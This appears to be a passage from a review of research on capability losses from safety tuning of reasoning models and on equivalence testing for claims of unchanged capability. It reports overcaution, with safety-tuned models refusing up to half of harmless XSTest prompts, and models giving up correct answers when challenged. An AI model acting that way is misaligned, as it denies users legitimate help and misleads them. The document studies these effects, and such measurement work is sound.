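Huang and colleagues tuned three reasoning models: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (here DeepSeek-32B). All three descend from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model. DirectRefusal's fixed reasoning is a single sentence, "I should not answer this question!", while SafeChain's runs to several paragraphs. Each training run changed all of the model's weights.

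The researchers measured harmfulness by asking each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and counting the harmful answers. They measured capability with the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, GPQA and MATH500. The scores are consistent with test sets of 30, 198 and 500 questions, respectively. The table shows percentages for s1.1-32B.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
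|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost nearly half its MATH500 score, and its GPQA score fell to within about ten points of what guessing would give. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered scores much less. The average loss after SafeChain was 7.1 points, but this average weights the three benchmarks equally, so three AIME questions account for almost half of it. If every question is weighted equally, the loss is 5.2 points.

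Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points and DeepSeek-32B's by only 1.0, which is two questions. SafeChain also did little to make the models safer. DeepSeek-32B's share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%, while LIMO-32B's rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

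Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable. That is a lot to infer from three models with a common parent and one training method, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results. The size of the loss is also uncertain. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* repeats the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B with the same learning rate and number of passes. GPQA accuracy again ended at 35.4%, but MATH500 accuracy fell by 18.2 points instead of 42.8. Either the training runs or the evaluation settings must have differed enough to more than double the loss.

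### Methods that lose less

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* proposes having the reference model rewrite the reasoning and answers in the safety data in its own words before training. The paper tests this on s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples: STAR-1, whose reasoning applies written safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows three fixed steps. The table shows the change in average accuracy over four benchmarks, in points, relative to the model before safety tuning.

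| Safety data | Original wording | Rewritten by the model |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | −39.3 | −9.1 |
| STAR-1 | −17.1 | −13.7 |
| R1-ACT | −36.7 | −15.5 |

The paper's headline improvement of 30.2 points on DirectRefusal is the gap between two tuned models, and the better one still lost 9.1 points.

The loss disappeared only when the training used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model. Average accuracy then rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and the average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because the QLoRA run on the original data apparently changed the model very little. The paper lists three safety scores for that run that match the untuned model's to the last decimal.

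A model can also write its own safety data from the start. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give a model harmful questions with an instruction to refuse, keep the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and train the model to respond that way without the instruction. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a method called OPSA, in which the model writes new responses throughout training. A frozen copy of the model that has seen a safety instruction provides the target probabilities for each token.

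Fu and colleagues compared these two methods with SafeChain on five reasoning models, training all the weights each time. The changes below are changes in average accuracy across two mathematics benchmarks, GPQA and two programming benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | −12.7 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | −5.1 | −3.6 | +0.6 |
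| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | −3.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 |

The scores on individual benchmarks look worse than the averages. All 15 tuned models did worse than their reference model on both mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH500. OPSA lowered Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score by 11.6 points, three times its average loss. The 2.5-point average gain for Qwen3-8B comes entirely from programming, including a 10.4-point rise on HumanEval. Its other three scores fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points. SafeChain raised the same model's HumanEval score by 9.8 points. Neither method plausibly teaches a model to program, so safety tuning may have changed something simpler, such as how the model formats its code.

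Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning and try to prevent the loss mathematically. At each step they calculate two gradients, one for safety (g_s) and one for reasoning (g_r). If following one would undo progress on the other, their inner product is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

A very small step along the corrected gradient does not reduce the reasoning reward. For the larger steps used in practice, Sun and colleagues prove only that the loss of reward stays below a bound that grows with the squared step sizes. The proof also covers only the training reward, which need not match benchmark scores. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on MATH500 before tuning, 93.1% after tuning with the correction and 90.6% after tuning without it. On LiveCodeBench, the correction recovered only about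 one point of a seven-point loss. When they tuned the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) train for safety without gradients. Their method, ESPG, makes random changes to a model's weights, moves toward the changes that score best on safety and helpfulness, and pulls the weights back toward their starting values. On VibeThinker-3B, it reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a net loss of one problem. A version trained with GRPO on more data solved ten fewer problems than the original model and was hardly any safer. Each result comes from a single training run.

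*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) uses "slight" for a wide range of changes in four smaller models after safety tuning, from −3.15 to +0.69 points on MMLU and as low as −3.67 on ARC-Challenge, a science test. All four models gained 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. An average over the paper's five benchmarks would therefore show a gain for every model, although TruthfulQA arguably measures alignment more than general capability.

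### Why capability falls

Researchers offer four main explanations for why safety training can reduce capability: the tuned model refuses questions it should answer, the safety data are unlike anything the model would write itself, the model learns from the data to reason too briefly, or the training overwrites weights that its other abilities depend on. These explanations can overlap; for instance, unfamiliar data may cause larger changes to the weights.

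Excessive refusal is the easiest effect of safety training to separate from the others. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on DirectRefusal using LoRA, its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, rose from 0.8% to 32.0%, but its average reasoning score fell by only 0.2 points. Among the versions of s1.1-7B trained on the original datasets, the STAR-1 model refused 51% of the harmless XSTest prompts and the R1-ACT model only 19%, yet the R1-ACT model lost more than twice as much reasoning accuracy. A model can therefore refuse far too often and still do mathematics well, presumably because mathematics problems don't look dangerous.

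Some low scores may still reflect missing answers rather than wrong ones. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. Guessing would give at least 10%, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable answer, whether because it refused, ran out of tokens or used the wrong format. An evaluator can find out which by reading a sample of the responses.

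The rewriting experiments are the best evidence that unfamiliar data matter. With 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy was 29.0% when none were rewritten and 66.4% when all were, although the harmful questions stayed the same. However, rewriting also replaced a single repeated sentence with more varied and probably longer reasoning. Rewriting STAR-1, which already had detailed reasoning, recovered only 3.4 points. Unless STAR-1's style was already close to the model's own, this suggests that much of the gain on DirectRefusal came from replacing the repeated sentence.

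Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-32B lost so little capability from training on SafeChain because another DeepSeek model wrote that dataset. Fu and colleagues' results only partly support this. Of their two DeepSeek models, the smaller lost less from training on SafeChain than from training on data it wrote itself, but the larger lost more. All five models still lost between 0.7 and 7.4 points when trained on their own data under ThinkSafe, so unfamiliar data cannot fully explain the losses.

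Fu and colleagues argue that the rest of the capability loss comes from training on the wrong part of the response. They compared an ordinary model with a copy given a safety instruction and found the two differed most in the first ten tokens, where a model begins either to refuse or to comply. Standard training weights every token equally, so most of the training goes to text that has little to do with that decision. OPSA concentrates on the tokens where the two models differ. It loses less capability than ThinkSafe, but it differs from ThinkSafe both in using fresh responses and in how it calculates the error, so the experiment cannot show which of these helps.

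The loss of reasoning ability depends on how much training changes the weights, and short reasoning in the training examples seems to contribute too. DirectRefusal, which uses short examples, did far more damage to s1.1-32B than SafeChain did. But the LoRA training in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* used the same short examples and largely preserved reasoning, so short examples alone are not enough to cause a large loss.

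The paper found that full training altered most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model in the equivalent of roughly 40 to 100 independent directions. LoRA restricted each change to a single direction and made the models about as safe. This fits the view in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) that the tax is a form of forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. Kim and colleagues linked forgetting to the choice of data in general preference training, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Training lowered general capability by 0.08 points when the original model gave both answers similar probabilities, and by 0.84 points when it gave one a much higher probability. The gain in alignment was the same in both cases.

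LoRA's advantage can partly reflect weaker safety tuning. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score by 1.1 points when Lee and colleagues used LoRA and by 13.4 points when Fu and colleagues trained all the weights. But the LoRA version still gave harmful answers to 40.4% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with only 7.6% for the fully trained version. A fair comparison of two methods needs models that are about equally safe.

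LoRA may also protect some abilities better than others. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* finds that LoRA does not help preserve instruction following. Mou and colleagues recommend it for instruction-tuned models, but the scores discussed earlier from their study measure knowledge and mathematics.

### A study that compares only tuned models

*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model becomes safer if its training presents safety rules as part of its identity. The study wrote the same rules in several formats, including a plain list, the creed of an invented faith and a direct style that didn't mention identity. It used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 130 examples in each format. The direct style worked best, raising the refusal rate on HarmBench by 14.7 to 25.9 points.

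Zhang also reports that the safety gains came without meaningful loss of capability, citing MMLU scores that differed by at most 0.24 points within each family and ARC-Challenge scores that differed by at most 0.94. These differences are among the four tuned versions of each model, and the capability table, unlike the safety table, has no row for the untuned models. If tuning had lowered all four versions' scores by five points, the differences between them would be just as small.

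The data could probably show that the plain rules and the direct style are equivalent within one point for the Llama model. MMLU's standard test set has 14,042 questions, so even with a discordance of 20%, a difference of 0.24 points would have a 90% interval of about −0.9 to +0.4. Zhang would only have to run the three original models on the same benchmarks to learn whether safety tuning itself reduced capability.

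### What the published scores could certify

Without the result for each question, a reader can still calculate the 90% interval by assuming plausible rates of discordance, which are 5%, 10% and 20% in the table. The table's intervals were calculated from the published scores rather than taken from the studies, and they assume that each score is based on one answer per question. They apply to particular checkpoints, so they don't include variation between training runs.

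| Comparison | Questions | Difference | Interval at 5% | At 10% | At 20% | Within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: DeepSeek-32B, SafeChain, GPQA | 198 | −1.0 | −3.6 to +1.6 | −4.7 to +2.7 | −6.2 to +4.2 | not shown |
| Latif and colleagues: VibeThinker-3B, ESPG, mathematics | 200 | −0.5 | −3.1 to +2.1 | −4.2 to +3.2 | impossible | not shown |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal with QLoRA: s1.1-7B, MATH500 | 500 | −0.6 | −2.2 to +1.0 | −2.9 to +1.7 | −3.9 to +2.7 | not shown |
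| The same two models, MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 | −1.0 to 0.0 | −1.2 to +0.2 | yes |
| Sun and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 14,042 | −1.3 | −1.7 to −1.0 | −1.8 to −0.9 | −2.0 to −0.7 | yes |

Even a very small observed loss on a short test is weak evidence that capability is unchanged. On a 200-problem test, VibeThinker-3B made 14 mistakes before tuning and 15 after, so the two versions could disagree on as few as 1 problem or as many as 29. Even if they disagree on only one, by an exact calculation, the true loss could still be as large as about 2.35 points. These scores therefore could not have established equivalence within two points, whichever problems each version got wrong.

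Large benchmarks can show whether two models' scores are equivalent even without results for each question. The two s1.1-7B models score 28.7% and 28.2% on MMLU-Pro, so their discordance is at most 56.9%. Even at that maximum, the interval for the difference is −1.6 to +0.6 percentage points. OPSA lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the 1,319 GSM8K problems from 95.5% to 95.1%. The two versions can disagree on at most 9.4% of the problems, so the widest possible interval is −1.8 to +1.0 points.

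On MMLU-Pro, the untuned s1.1-7B scored only half as high as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 57.4% without s1.1-7B's reasoning training, perhaps because the 5,000-token limit cut off many of s1.1-7B's answers. The tuned and untuned models are equivalent under that limit, but they might not be if both could finish their answers.

The last row assumes that Sun and colleagues used the whole standard MMLU test. On that assumption, their tuned DeepSeek-R1 is both significantly worse than the original and equivalent to it within two points. If *Addition by Subtraction* also used the whole test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MMLU loss of 3.15 points has an interval of about −3.8 to −2.5 even at 20% discordance, so this "slight" change is clearly larger than two points.

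### How large the losses are

Measured losses range from almost nothing to most of a model's reasoning ability. Negative numbers in the table are losses, in points. The averages come from different sets of benchmarks, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Safety tuning | Change in average score | Largest loss on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, original DirectRefusal, STAR-1 or R1-ACT | −39.3 to −17.1 | 71.2 (MATH500) |
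| All weights, SafeChain | −12.7 to +0.2 | 17.7 (HumanEval) |
| All weights, rewritten or self-written data | −15.5 to −0.7 | 22.4 (MATH500) |
| LoRA or QLoRA, various data | −5.1 to +1.4 | 10.0 (AIME 2024) |
| OPSA | −3.7 to +2.5 | 11.6 (MATH500) |
| Sun and colleagues, models up to 14 billion parameters | −0.7 to +1.5 | 6.0 (LiveCodeBench) |

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming that safety training must reduce capability, and the experiments that found almost no loss support that view. Small models usually lose more capability than large ones from the same method, but large models can lose it too, as the 32-billion-parameter models trained on DirectRefusal did.

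Mathematics scores fall most consistently. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, hold up better, changing by between −3.2 and +1.8 points in the work of Sun and colleagues and in *Addition by Subtraction*. *Alignment Pretraining* studies a different kind of training and also reports largely unchanged MMLU scores, with some losses on reasoning tests. Programming scores rise in some cases and fall in others, sometimes by ten points.

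A loss of 20 or 40 points is obvious without a sensitive test. For the gentler methods, evaluators must look for losses of about one to four points on average, and perhaps six to twelve on a single benchmark. With a discordance of 10%, a one-sided test at the 5% level on MATH500's 500 problems would detect a four-point loss about 89% of the time, but a two-point loss only 41% of the time. At the same discordance, even identical scores would fail TOST at ±2 points, because the interval would extend 2.3 points either side of zero.

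## Published claims of unchanged capability, and the tests behind them

Wu et al. and Sun et al. both reported that safety tuning preserved their models' capabilities. Developers make similar claims after compressing a model, putting other software around it or training it to forget something. Singh examined a set of these claims about compressed models, and other researchers have run their own equivalence tests.

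### Claims about compressed models

Developers often release compressed models with claims such as "negligible degradation". To find the evidence behind these claims, Singh searched papers that introduce compression methods, official model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) and blog posts, and documentation from companies whose software runs the models. He set his rules before calculating any results and included every claim that met them. He found 17 claims but dropped one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in its source.

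| What the source provides | Sources, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A margin declared in advance | 0 |
| A number, but only one describing the measured result | 6 |
| Only words such as "negligible" or "matches" | 10 |
| The result for each question, on the benchmarks behind the claim | 0 |
| The result for each question, but only on other benchmarks | 3 |
| Enough information to judge whether there were enough questions | 11 |

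Singh did this work alone. Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details of each claim, and he resolved the differences between their results, so no second person checked the classification.

The six sources that gave a number reported a result, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept. A result cannot serve as a margin, as Singh's own analysis shows. At one stage he used the largest difference each source had reported as its margin, which raised the number of claims with too few questions from one to five. A very small reported difference then became a very narrow margin, which required an enormous benchmark to test, so a claim looked worse when the model had done better. He later withdrew that analysis and returned to a margin of ±2 points for every claim.

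Five of the 16 claims could not be assessed even against this outside margin. Four sources left out the number of questions or the original model's score, or showed their main evidence only in a chart. Two of these are among the most cited results in the field. The fifth claim, from the paper on the compression method AWQ, concerns image captions, which are scored on a scale, so the formula for right-or-wrong answers does not apply.

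For the other 11, Singh estimated the discordance from similar compressed models and calculated how many questions a test at ±2 points would need. Ten of the evaluations had enough. The paper on GPTQ, another compression method, used 1,838 questions, fewer than the estimated 2,010 needed. That shortfall is uncertain because the estimate assumes a discordance of 13.0%, and 1,838 questions would have been enough at 11.9%.

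So the developers had mostly done the part that takes the most resources, running a large evaluation. They had left out two steps that take little effort: stating beforehand what difference they would accept, and publishing a file of answers, which Singh estimates at a few megabytes. He argues that without this file nobody outside the company can run the paired test, which is a real obstacle except on very large benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, where the two scores can be enough.

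Singh's sample sizes are large enough for a claim of "negligible degradation" but too small for TOST. The GPTQ evaluation would have needed about 2,780 questions to support a claim that the compressed model "matches" the original, and some of the other ten evaluations may also have too few. Even with enough questions, a model might not pass the test, which nobody has run.

Singh does not call any of the claims false, and he warns that 16 sources cannot show how common these omissions are. His rules counted only sentences and captions, so they probably missed the vaguest claims. Among six model cards from one publisher, all based on the same kind of evidence, three stated the claim in a sentence, two put the scores side by side, and one gave it only in a table cell.

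He recommends that developers declare a margin, run the paired equivalence test at that margin, report the discordance next to the difference in scores, compare the number of questions with the number needed, and publish the result for each question. He rewrote the report on one of his own evaluations this way and needed no new measurements.

### Identical scores from different answers

Some organizations publish every answer, though not for the claims in the audit. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from two such archives. Each comparison is between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark or part of one. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The first archive covers models from around 2023 that volunteers compressed and submitted to a public leaderboard. The second covers versions of Llama 3.1 that the software company Red Hat compressed and tested itself.

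| | Volunteers' versions | Red Hat's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median size of the difference in scores | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within ±2 points | 68 (4.9%) | 53 (17.2%) |
| Significantly different | 371 (26.5%) | 19 (6.1%) |
| Neither | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

The last three rows add up to slightly more than the total because eight comparisons in the first archive and three in the second were both significantly different and equivalent.

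About 70% of the comparisons in one archive and 78% in the other show neither a difference nor equivalence, mainly because many of the tests are short. At the median discordance, TOST at ±2 points needs about 2,900 questions in the first archive and 1,030 in the second for 80% power, while a single MMLU subject may have 200 or fewer. Red Hat's models changed less and passed the equivalence test more often, but most of their comparisons are still inconclusive.

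Across the whole collection, the median discordance is 12.0% and the median difference in scores is 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. Singh reads this as a measure of how much change a small difference in scores conceals. But the ratio also depends on the number of questions in the test. If two models have the same true accuracy and a discordance of 12%, chance alone typically produces a ratio of about 5.4 on 110 questions and about 16 on 1,000. An evaluator therefore shouldn't multiply a published difference by five to estimate the discordance on a benchmark of another size.

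In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same score. In 128 of these, the two models got different questions right, and the median discordance among all 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case is a volunteer's compressed version of a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on an MMLU subject with 198 questions. It missed 34 questions that the original got right and got 34 right that the original missed. Its developer could truthfully report no change in accuracy, but the standard error is 4.2 points and the 90% interval runs from −6.9 to +6.9, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

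If the claim is about average accuracy, the 68 changed answers don't matter in themselves, because gains can make up for losses. But they do matter if the claim is that the model "behaves the same", which no test of average accuracy can support.

Singh also found leaderboard entries in which the original and the compressed model had answered entirely different sets of questions. The leaderboard showed two scores for the same benchmark, and readers had to open the files of individual answers to discover that the comparison was not paired.

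Choosing between two treatments is harder than checking one of them. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed four models with both GPTQ and AWQ. Each method uses a sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights, and he repeated the compression with five different samples. On five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed with the sample. In one case, the two methods differed by an average of 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, with a discordance of 17.7%. TOST at ±2 points would have needed about 3,800 problems. Researchers who compare two safety-tuning recipes after one training run of each could similarly pick the worse one.

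### Why compression is only an analogy

The developer of a compressed model wants every answer to stay the same. The changes in Singh's collection come from storing numbers less precisely, which can lower accuracy but does not train the model toward any particular kind of answer. Gains and losses therefore often nearly cancel.

In safety tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of new behavior in order to change some of its answers. The side effects can then all push scores in the same direction. A model that has learned to reason briefly will fail many difficult mathematics problems it used to solve, and will solve few that it used to fail. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored 42.8 points lower on MATH500, so its discordance was at least 42.8% and most of the changes were losses. Safety-tuned models can also lose marks by refusing harmless questions, which compressed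 models don't usually start doing.

The gentler safety methods may resemble compression more closely, especially those that train only a few added parameters. We can't tell from Singh's figures, because they describe models that volunteers chose to submit to a leaderboard or that one company chose to publish. The same test can be used on safety tuning, but Singh's figures for typical discordance and the share of models that pass can't be assumed to apply.

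### A preregistered test of scaffolds

A scaffold is software that calls a language model several times and passes its outputs from one step to the next. Developers usually measure safety on the bare model, although many people use it inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the scores stay the same. He used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and compared direct use with three scaffolds:

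- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

The four benchmarks measure safety rather than capability. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common falsehoods, and a sycophancy test for agreement with whatever opinion the user holds. The fourth combines XSTest with a similar set, OR-Bench, to check that a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The four benchmarks have 2,617 questions in total, and Gringras analyzed 60,112 answers. Each answer counts as safe or unsafe, so the data are binary, like right and wrong answers on a capability benchmark.

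Gringras registered a margin of ±2 points before collecting the data. He chose two points because he thinks it is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. He adds that it is smaller than the spread between the models on any of the benchmarks.

Averaged across all results, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. The 90% intervals are −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, so Gringras reports both scaffolds as significantly worse than direct use and also equivalent to it. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points. The results are very different when each benchmark is tested separately. The table shows these differences in points, with 90% intervals, and the four comparisons that pass the equivalence test are in bold.

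| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | **−0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31)** | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
| Sycophancy | **+0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70)** | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) |
| TruthfulQA | **+0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29)** | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | **−0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28)** | +6.68 (+5.04 to +8.35) |

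The multi-agent scaffold passes on average only because a 7.6-point loss on BBQ offsets gains on TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test. A developer who relied on the average would call the scaffold harmless and miss a large increase in biased or otherwise wrong answers on BBQ.

Averaging over models also hides large changes in individual models. Map-reduce on the sycophancy test came within a tenth of a point of passing, with an average change of +0.24, yet Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on that test and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Gringras calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions together with all the models' answers, which handles the pairing correctly. But he did not resample the models, so the results describe the average of these six and provide little evidence about other models.

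Based on the same intervals, eight of the 12 comparisons would pass instead of four if the claim were only that a scaffold does not lower the safety score by two points or more. In the four additional comparisons, the scaffold may have raised the score by more than two points. For the claim of equivalence, only one comparison passes at a margin of ±1 point, five pass at ±3 and six at ±5.

Pairing made the test much more precise. When Gringras treated the two sets of answers as independent, the interval for ReAct became almost twice as wide, although both averages would still have passed. In a smaller experiment, he put the same questions to five models in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores on a test of factual recall with only ten questions differed by one point. The difference was not significant, but he states that this does not establish equivalence.

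### A test of what a model keeps after unlearning

Unlearning resembles safety tuning more closely than compression does, because it is further training meant to remove an unwanted behavior. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) studied unlearning as a remedy for copyright infringement. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on passages from old Dutch books, in separate English and modern Dutch versions, until it reproduced them almost word for word. Then they trained it to forget roughly 130 of the passages and keep roughly 350 others. They used three measures of word overlap and a judge model to score, from 0 to 1, how closely its outputs resembled the original passages.

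Side effects appeared in the passages that the model was supposed to keep. Scharrenberg and Sun chose a margin of ±0.1, which is half a step on the judge's five-level scale and, in their view, the smallest difference that matters in practice. They tested nine measures in two languages, and none of the 18 comparisons passed the equivalence test. Average similarity fell by 0.08 to 0.50.

The paper's text describes these as comparisons with the original model, before it was trained on the books, but the results table contradicts this. The reference model's scores in the table are 0.92 to 1.00, which only the model trained on the books achieved. The original model averaged 0.30 or lower on these kinds of measure. The tests therefore compare the model just before unlearning with the model just after, which is also the right comparison for safety tuning.

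The samples were probably very small, so the 18 failed tests do not prove that there were 18 large changes. The share of passages that the models reproduced exactly was 0.45, 0.55, 0.95 or 1.00. These are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 passages per comparison. For one Dutch measure, the similarity of the sequence of scenes, the published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.09. The 90% interval then extends about 0.15 either side of the observed difference, so it could not have fitted inside ±0.1 even if the two averages had been identical.

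The same results also show that the ordinary significance test can mislead. For the Dutch model, the judge's scores did not differ significantly before and after unlearning, and Scharrenberg and Sun take this to mean that most of the model's behavior on the retained passages stayed "statistically similar". But the score for similarity in the sequence of scenes fell from 0.96 to 0.76, a whole step on the judge's scale. The equivalence test correctly does not rule out a large change.

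The similarity scores don't measure capability in the usual sense, because a model that copies old novels less closely may still write just as well. A study of safety tuning would need to use answers to a few thousand benchmark questions instead of similarity scores for 20 passages.

### Results that settle nothing

Equivalence tests are useful partly because they reveal a shortage of data. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* provides an example from work on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Online services often return probabilities for only the model's most likely tokens. The paper tests whether this truncation distorts a common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

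Truncation passed the equivalence test with a preset margin of 0.02. The largest change in four conditions was 0.00006, more than 300 times smaller than the margin. A mathematical argument supports this result, since the probability of the answer tokens that the service leaves out limits the effect on confidence. The choice of method for combining probabilities into one confidence score had a much larger effect, changing the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29.

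The paper also compares three pairs of measurement conditions on GPQA Diamond, using the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome). With 198 questions and a margin of 0.015, all three comparisons were inconclusive. For one pair, which differed in temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), the confidence interval excluded zero, so there was evidence of a difference, but not enough to tell whether it exceeded the margin.

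Huang and colleagues apparently used 198 questions for GPQA. With that many questions, TOST on accuracy needs a margin of at least about ±4.7 points to reach 80% power if the discordance is 5%, or ±6.6 points if it is 10%.

Tests of agents are often much smaller still, because each task can involve a long conversation and many actions. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies a way of sampling an agent's actions so that it obeys fixed rules, such as checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund. The paper tests part of the method on 15 customer-service tasks and describes every comparison of outcomes as inconclusive. Even if two agents had had the same result on all 15 tasks, the data would not have ruled out a loss of 18 percentage points at the 5% level.

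Shihab and colleagues report another null result in the same paper that is more informative. They compared how many sampling steps two versions of their method needed with a Qwen model. The ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.08, so the two step counts are probably within about 10% of each other. Readers can see this difference between the null results only because the paper gives an interval for this one and the number of tasks for the other.

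Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, come close to an equivalence claim about training. They argue that the architecture of language models limits how many exact steps a model can follow in sequence, so further training should help very little. They predict a gain below 3 points and take a rival explanation to predict at least 5. They base the second figure on the average gain of 5.7 points for 12 models under another condition in the study. The observed gain was 0.9 points.

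That result fits their prediction, but it rules out a gain of 3 points only if the upper end of the confidence interval is also below 3. If the estimate came from three training runs, for example, the standard deviation between runs would have to be less than about 1.2 points.

### Accuracy on the first answer and after a challenge

Even a conclusive test covers only the situation in which the evaluator measured the models. Most benchmarks record a single answer, but users often dispute what a model tells them. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) asked each model 327 questions, showed it a counterargument from each of 17 challengers (15 other models, the model's own starting version and its own critique) and recorded its final answer.

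When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the correct answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the correct answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 93.2%. Gemma-2 9B usually gave in in both cases, while Qwen3-8B usually gave in only when the challenger was right.

Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models to argue against their own answers and judge whether the objection was sound. Against 11 strong challengers, the trained Qwen model gave up a correct answer 25.3 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training, and the Gemma model 36.1 points less often. They report that this improvement did not reduce accuracy on the first answer. Ordinary training for accuracy improved the first answer but hardly changed how often the model abandoned it.

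The two abilities can therefore change independently. A safety-tuned model could match its reference on every ordinary benchmark and still abandon correct answers more or less readily than the reference does. It might abandon them more readily if, for example, the safety examples rewarded it for deferring. An equivalence test on first answers would not detect a change in either direction.

In a test on disputed answers, the effective sample size would depend on how strongly exchanges about the same question are correlated. The 327 questions and 17 challengers produce 5,559 exchanges for each model. If these were all independent and the discordance were 10%, TOST would have 80% power at a margin of ±1.2 points. If the 17 exchanges about each question always changed together, the same power would require a margin of ±5.1 points. Resampling whole questions would show where between these two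 figures the true margin lies.

### The margins side by side

The margins in these studies differ in size and origin. Choi and colleagues, who compared puzzles in English and Korean, took their margin of ±10 points from the tolerance used to sort their benchmark's puzzles into difficulty levels.

| Study and comparison | Margin | Stated basis for the margin | Sample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
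| Singh: compressed and original models, accuracy | ±2 points | registered in advance | 1,707 comparisons of varying length | 121 equivalent |
| Gringras: scaffolds and direct use, safety scores | ±2 points | smallest difference that could affect deployment | 2,617 questions, six models | 2 of 3 scaffolds equivalent on average, 4 of 12 comparisons by benchmark |
| Scharrenberg and Sun: before and after unlearning, similarity to retained texts | ±0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 | half a step on the judge's scale | probably about 20 passages | 0 of 18 equivalent |
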